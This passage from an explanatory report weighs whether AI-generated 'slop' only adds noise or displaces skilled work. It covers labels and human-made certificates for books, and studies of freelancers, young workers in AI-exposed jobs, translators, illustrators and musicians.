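The stock-image site shows that a label doesn't necessarily put buyers off. But its customers mostly want a suitable illustration, while some readers care who wrote a novel as well as whether it entertains them. Sales figures also can't separate the effect of a label from the effect of quality. Separating them takes an experiment in which some buyers see an item labelled as AI-made and others see the same item labelled as human-made.

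If a voluntary AI label reduces sales, it puts honest sellers at a disadvantage, as disclosure can in open-source projects. About 5,300 of the novels Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled contained detectable AI text. None disclosed it, which suggests that authors expect disclosure to hurt them. The EU's labelling rules won't change this, because they don't require visible labels on the text of novels.

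The stock-image site made its labels work by suspending sellers who lie about using AI and removing all their images. Lying also can't earn sellers a higher price, because every image costs the same. Amazon already collects the information for such a label, but authors would have more reason to lie if customers could see it.

A human-made certificate reverses the incentive by giving honest authors a reason to apply. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation that also wants compulsory AI labels, offers one. Such a certificate is reliable evidence of human authorship only if authors of AI books find it hard to get. If the certifier relies on an author's word, a false claim has no penalty until somebody exposes it. Publishers can be fooled too. In 2026, Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it.

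Running each book through a good detector would make a certificate much more reliable. Suppose 1,000 authors apply and 200 of them submit books written entirely by AI. Without a check, a fifth of the certificates would be false. A detector that catches 97 per cent of the AI books and wrongly flags no others would let six through, or 0.7 per cent of those certified. If the 200 authors edited the AI text heavily enough that the detector caught only 80 per cent of their books, 40 would get through, or almost 5 per cent of those certified.

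Deciding what "human-made" means is harder. A certifier has to say whether an author may use AI to plot a novel, translate it or polish its sentences, and neither a detector nor a set of drafts can reliably show how the author worked. For some goods, a certificate of quality is easier to check. CGTrader advises sellers of printable 3D models to stress that they have test-printed them, and a buyer can check that by printing one.

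## Does slop displace skilled work or only add noise?

AI has taken work from freelance writers, translators and illustrators, and it has probably made some employers slower to hire beginners. Slop explains only part of this, because much of the AI output that replaces people is good enough for the clients who asked for it. Slop itself does most harm in crowded markets such as self-published fiction, where it competes with skilled work for readers and money.

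### Four ways to lose work

If slop only adds noise, people who don't use AI should keep their sales and pay, and newcomers should still find a way in, even as the supply of AI work soars. If slop displaces people, sales, pay or the number of newcomers should fall. Such a fall isn't enough to blame slop, though, because people can lose work to AI in four ways.

A client may accept worse work if it is much cheaper. Suppose a shop pays a writer $50 for a product description that brings in $60, a gain of $10. A chatbot's description brings in only $15 but costs almost nothing, so the shop gains nearly $15 and drops the writer. Although the shop asked for this text, its customers didn't, and to them it may well be slop.

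AI can also replace a person by doing the job well. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a paper on Bangladeshi freelancers, cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent. A client who needs a fixed amount of writing could pay for 40 per cent fewer hours and get better text.

Dilution can happen without anyone deciding to drop a particular person, because thousands of weak novels can each sell a few copies and together take a noticeable share of what readers spend.

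Beginners may lose work even where experienced people don't, if employers give AI the routine tasks that juniors used to do. Slop can make this worse by swamping employers with polished applications that reveal little about the applicant, as Galdin and Silbert found on Freelancer.com.

### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Economists got their first evidence from freelance websites, because contracts there are short and clients can change their habits quickly. The main studies compare changes in work exposed to AI with changes in other work on the same site, which cancels out anything that affected the whole site.

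*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, people offering writing and editing got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and their earnings fell by 5.2 per cent. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022. The average freelancer in the sample made about $200 a month on the site, so the loss was roughly $10 a month. The researchers' Brookings article, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, adds that the losses were still growing when their data ended.

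*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counted job posts on a large freelance site. It covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived.

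*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups by the skills they asked for. GPT-4o judged whether language models could replace each skill, complement it or leave it unaffected, and the researchers corrected its answers where they disagreed. Posts in the 12 replaceable groups fell by 7 per cent. Posts in the unaffected groups grew, so the replaceable groups ended up 25 per cent lower than if they had kept pace. Most of that gap is therefore growth that writers and translators missed, rather than a fall in the work they already had.

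The 2 per cent fall in jobs per freelancer is compatible with the 21 per cent fall in posts if many freelancers left. If 19 per cent left, for example, the rest would lose only about 2.5 per cent of their jobs on average. Hui and colleagues could see only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023, so anyone who had closed an account is missing. *AI and jobs* (2025), a literature review, describes research in which writing and translation lost both jobs and active freelancers after ChatGPT's release, with jobs falling faster.

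The data in all three studies end by September 2023, so they show the effects of models far weaker than today's. Newer models could have made the losses larger or shifted them to other kinds of work.

### Worse work or good replacements?

Job posts for routine text disappeared fastest. Teutloff and colleagues found that posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59 per cent and posts for real estate writing by 52 per cent, while jobs expected to last one to three weeks accounted for most of the decline in replaceable work. Many clients probably need such text only to be adequate, so cheap, mediocre AI writing is most likely to displace human writers there. Upwork's figures, reported in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), similarly show AI replacing simple, repetitive work. Upwork has a commercial interest in reassuring its freelancers, but its account fits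 the independent evidence.

Freelancers with strong track records lost at least as much as others, and some of the evidence suggests they lost more. Hui and colleagues judged quality by past earnings, client feedback, hourly rates and the skill that earlier jobs demanded. Their explanation is that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra. The same pattern would appear if clients were settling for cheaper, worse text.

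None of the three studies assessed the quality of the work that clients received instead, so they can't separate these explanations. Stock images offer a little more evidence. The predicted quality of new images rose while sellers who don't use AI lost sales, which suggests that decent AI pictures caused more of those losses than slop did.

### Fewer first jobs

Employees are harder to replace quickly than freelancers, because their jobs combine many tasks and their contracts last longer. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and estimates that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers of that age, after allowing for events that hit whole firms.

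The August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do and split them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. This is a 19 per cent fall in the exposed groups relative to the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). By the same measure, the relative fall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

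Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, so there is no sign of economy-wide job losses. The young workers' losses are easy to miss in the totals because these workers make up less than a tenth of the sample.

Employers made the cut mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose their jobs. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, though the records leave out bonuses, shares and overtime, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

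The researchers measured how people use AI in each occupation from records of conversations with Claude, which separate tasks handed over to the model from tasks done together with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but was flat or rising where they mostly work alongside AI. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over had about 10 per cent lower growth in young workers' employment. This difference makes AI a more convincing cause, since most rival explanations would not predict it.

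Even if AI is the cause, these figures are weak evidence about slop. Exposure measures which tasks a model could do, and an employer who lets AI draft routine reports usually has somebody check them. The loss of beginners' jobs in these records looks more like replacement by adequate work than by junk.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and offshoring

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing makes companies hire less. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) accepts that rates affect overall employment but argues that they are a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths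 of occupations, which went from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make or build things, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains some of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, returning relative employment to near its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The remaining 17 points came afterwards.

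Even among jobs that mostly have to be done in person, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk, young people's employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. This suggests that remote work and offshoring, which are closely linked because a job that someone can do from home is easier to move abroad, don't fully explain the slower growth. Lambert and Schindler (2026), whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, disagree. Using data from job advertisements and professional networking profiles, they found that accounting for remote work removes much of the link between AI exposure and hiring.

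Education is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the gap. Occupations exposed to AI employ far more graduates, and controlling for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3. Education could be a separate cause if schooling during the pandemic left graduates less prepared. It could also be part of how AI harms these occupations, since models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. In that case, controlling for education hides a real effect.

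The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. In a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll records for the same period. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the typical employer, but the survey ends before the gap's recent widening.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that AI adoption was not the main reason for falling early-career employment in Denmark. It also cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting AI reduced junior employment relative to senior employment, mostly by hiring more slowly. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and some may stop hiring juniors in anticipation of tools they haven't bought yet. *What is really happening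 to jobs?*, from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, concludes that AI probably has a small effect on total employment but may be partly to blame for new graduates' difficulties. That seems a fair reading of the American evidence.

### The missing office jobs

A November report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million (cited in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired, rather than to layoffs.

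The size of the gap depends on which years set the trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that a similar group of industries added 569,000 jobs a year between 2010 and 2019. Four more years at that rate would have added about 2.3 million jobs, and with the 700,000 lost, the shortfall would be about 3 million. That matches the title of *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist. A trend that starts in 2005 includes the financial crisis, so it is lower and makes the gap look smaller.

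A gap like this reflects everything that has changed since 2019. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible contributors. Employment in the industries Axios describes peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline.

The report also found that entry-level job advertisements in industries that use AI widely were 3 to 8 per cent below their average for 2021 to 2026, while those in the rest of the economy were almost unchanged. That average includes the hiring boom, so industries where hiring boomed most would be below it even without AI.

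The job losses don't suggest that slop is displacing workers either, because output in these industries kept growing while employment shrank by 1.9 per cent. If AI caused the losses, it was doing useful work. Companies that had hired too many people in 2021 could also have cut staff without producing less.

### Programmers and translators

Among programmers, the damage falls mainly on those starting their careers. Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, analysed nearly all American online job advertisements and found that vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. The fall was smaller in related technical occupations and absent in mechanical engineering. This comparison doesn't rule out higher interest rates as a cause, because they might also have hurt junior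 hiring more in software than elsewhere.

Employers raised their requirements mostly by asking for more experience under the same job titles. They may want someone who can supervise AI, or they may no longer trust applications from newcomers to show ability. Nobody has separated these two explanations, and only the second has much to do with slop. Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton, who found that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less likely to fill.

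The earnings evidence for programmers is mixed. *AI and jobs* reviews research showing that freelance web developers' average earnings rose after ChatGPT's release. In the payroll data, base pay grew somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, perhaps because the beginners firms stopped hiring were mainly the lowest-paid. People who make a living from free software can still lose income when fewer people visit their sites and buy their products, as Tailwind's creator did.

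Translators have lost more consistently. Teutloff and colleagues found 23 per cent fewer posts for translation between Western European languages relative to unaffected work. Qiao and colleagues, whom they cite, found that freelance translators had fewer opportunities and lower pay after ChatGPT's release. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a survey of 787 members of the Society of Authors, a British trade union, in which 36 per cent of translators reported losing work to AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer, and such surveys can't show how much income translators lost. Earlier research cited by Hui and colleagues found that Google's translation software had already reduced demand for translators before language models arrived.

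### Illustrators and musicians

Illustrators face losses both on freelance sites and in stock-image markets. A study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan, cited by Teutloff and colleagues, looked at designers who competed for work on a crowdsourcing site. When image generators arrived, the weaker designers left and the stronger ones moved to more complex projects. Illustrators on Pixiv and stock photographers also moved into niches. Moving to a niche may protect an individual's income, but it leaves beginners with fewer simple jobs to learn on.

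The largest estimates of AI's effect on musicians are forecasts. In December 2024, CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, predicted that AI would put 24 per cent of music creators' income at risk by 2028. It based this on a projection that AI music would by then bring in about 20 per cent of streaming services' revenue and about 60 per cent of the revenue of music libraries, which sell background music for films and advertisements.

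The streaming projection looks far too high for now. Genuine listening to AI tracks on Deezer would have to grow more than fortyfold to reach 20 per cent of plays, although the share may be larger on services that don't limit AI music as Deezer does. The projection for music libraries is easier to believe, because their customers, like buyers of stock images, can judge the whole item before paying. CISAC also represents the people whose income it says is at risk, and it uses such forecasts to argue for stronger protection.

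### Who has gained

The clearest gains went to people who build AI products. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for chatbot development nearly tripled and demand for machine learning rose by 24 per cent in the posts they studied. But posts for novices fell, even in the groups that AI complements. Liu and colleagues, whom the study cites, found that freelancers who adopted AI tools attracted more jobs.

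Among employees, experienced workers did best. Employment of workers in their forties and older grew slightly faster in occupations where people work alongside AI, by about 2 per cent for each standard deviation among those aged 41 to 49. The association is weak, but it fits the idea that AI is more useful to people who can judge its output.

Checking and repairing AI work takes a growing share of skilled people's time, but that doesn't mean they earn more. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers are moving from making things to validating what a model has made, and risk losing the skills that validating requires. It describes a trap in which lower pay leaves them less time to learn, which makes them even more dependent on AI. Studies of how freelancers use the tools support this warning, but the paper doesn't measure lost skill. Open-source maintainers do much of the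 same checking unpaid. No study has yet counted the paid jobs that consist of repairing AI work or shown that such jobs replace the ones lost.

Evidence of higher pay for recognised names is also hard to find. Hui and colleagues found that top freelancers on Upwork did no better than the rest, which is evidence against the idea that buyers overwhelmed by slop turn to people they already trust. However, an Upwork rating is a much weaker kind of reputation than a famous novelist's, and the study ended before slop became a common complaint.

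### Noise or displacement, market by market

| Market | Change in supply | People who don't use AI | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer | Daily AI uploads up ninefold | Lose under 0.5% of royalties if fraud filters work | Noise |
| Self-published novels | New e-books roughly tripled across Amazon | Revenue per book down in seven of eight genres | Dilution |
| Stock images | New images more than doubled | Sales down by about 30% | Displacement, mostly by decent AI work |
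| Freelance writing and translation | Not measured | Job posts down by about 25% against unaffected work | Displacement, quality unknown |
| Young staff in AI-exposed jobs | Not applicable | Employment 19% behind peers | Displacement, cause disputed |

The best evidence that slop itself does harm comes from self-published fiction, where AI-heavy books sold worse than the others but still took a growing share of sales. Slop may not explain the whole fall in revenue there, however. The view that slop only adds noise holds best where uploads are filtered before they reach the audience, as on Deezer.

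The evidence is thinnest for people whose income doesn't show up in public data. Composers of advertising music, illustrators working directly for publishers and translators employed by agencies don't appear in sales ranks or on freelance sites. American payroll records also miss freelancers in countries such as Bangladesh, who compete for foreign clients in a market with far more workers than jobs. If American clients stop hiring them, US employment figures won't show the loss.
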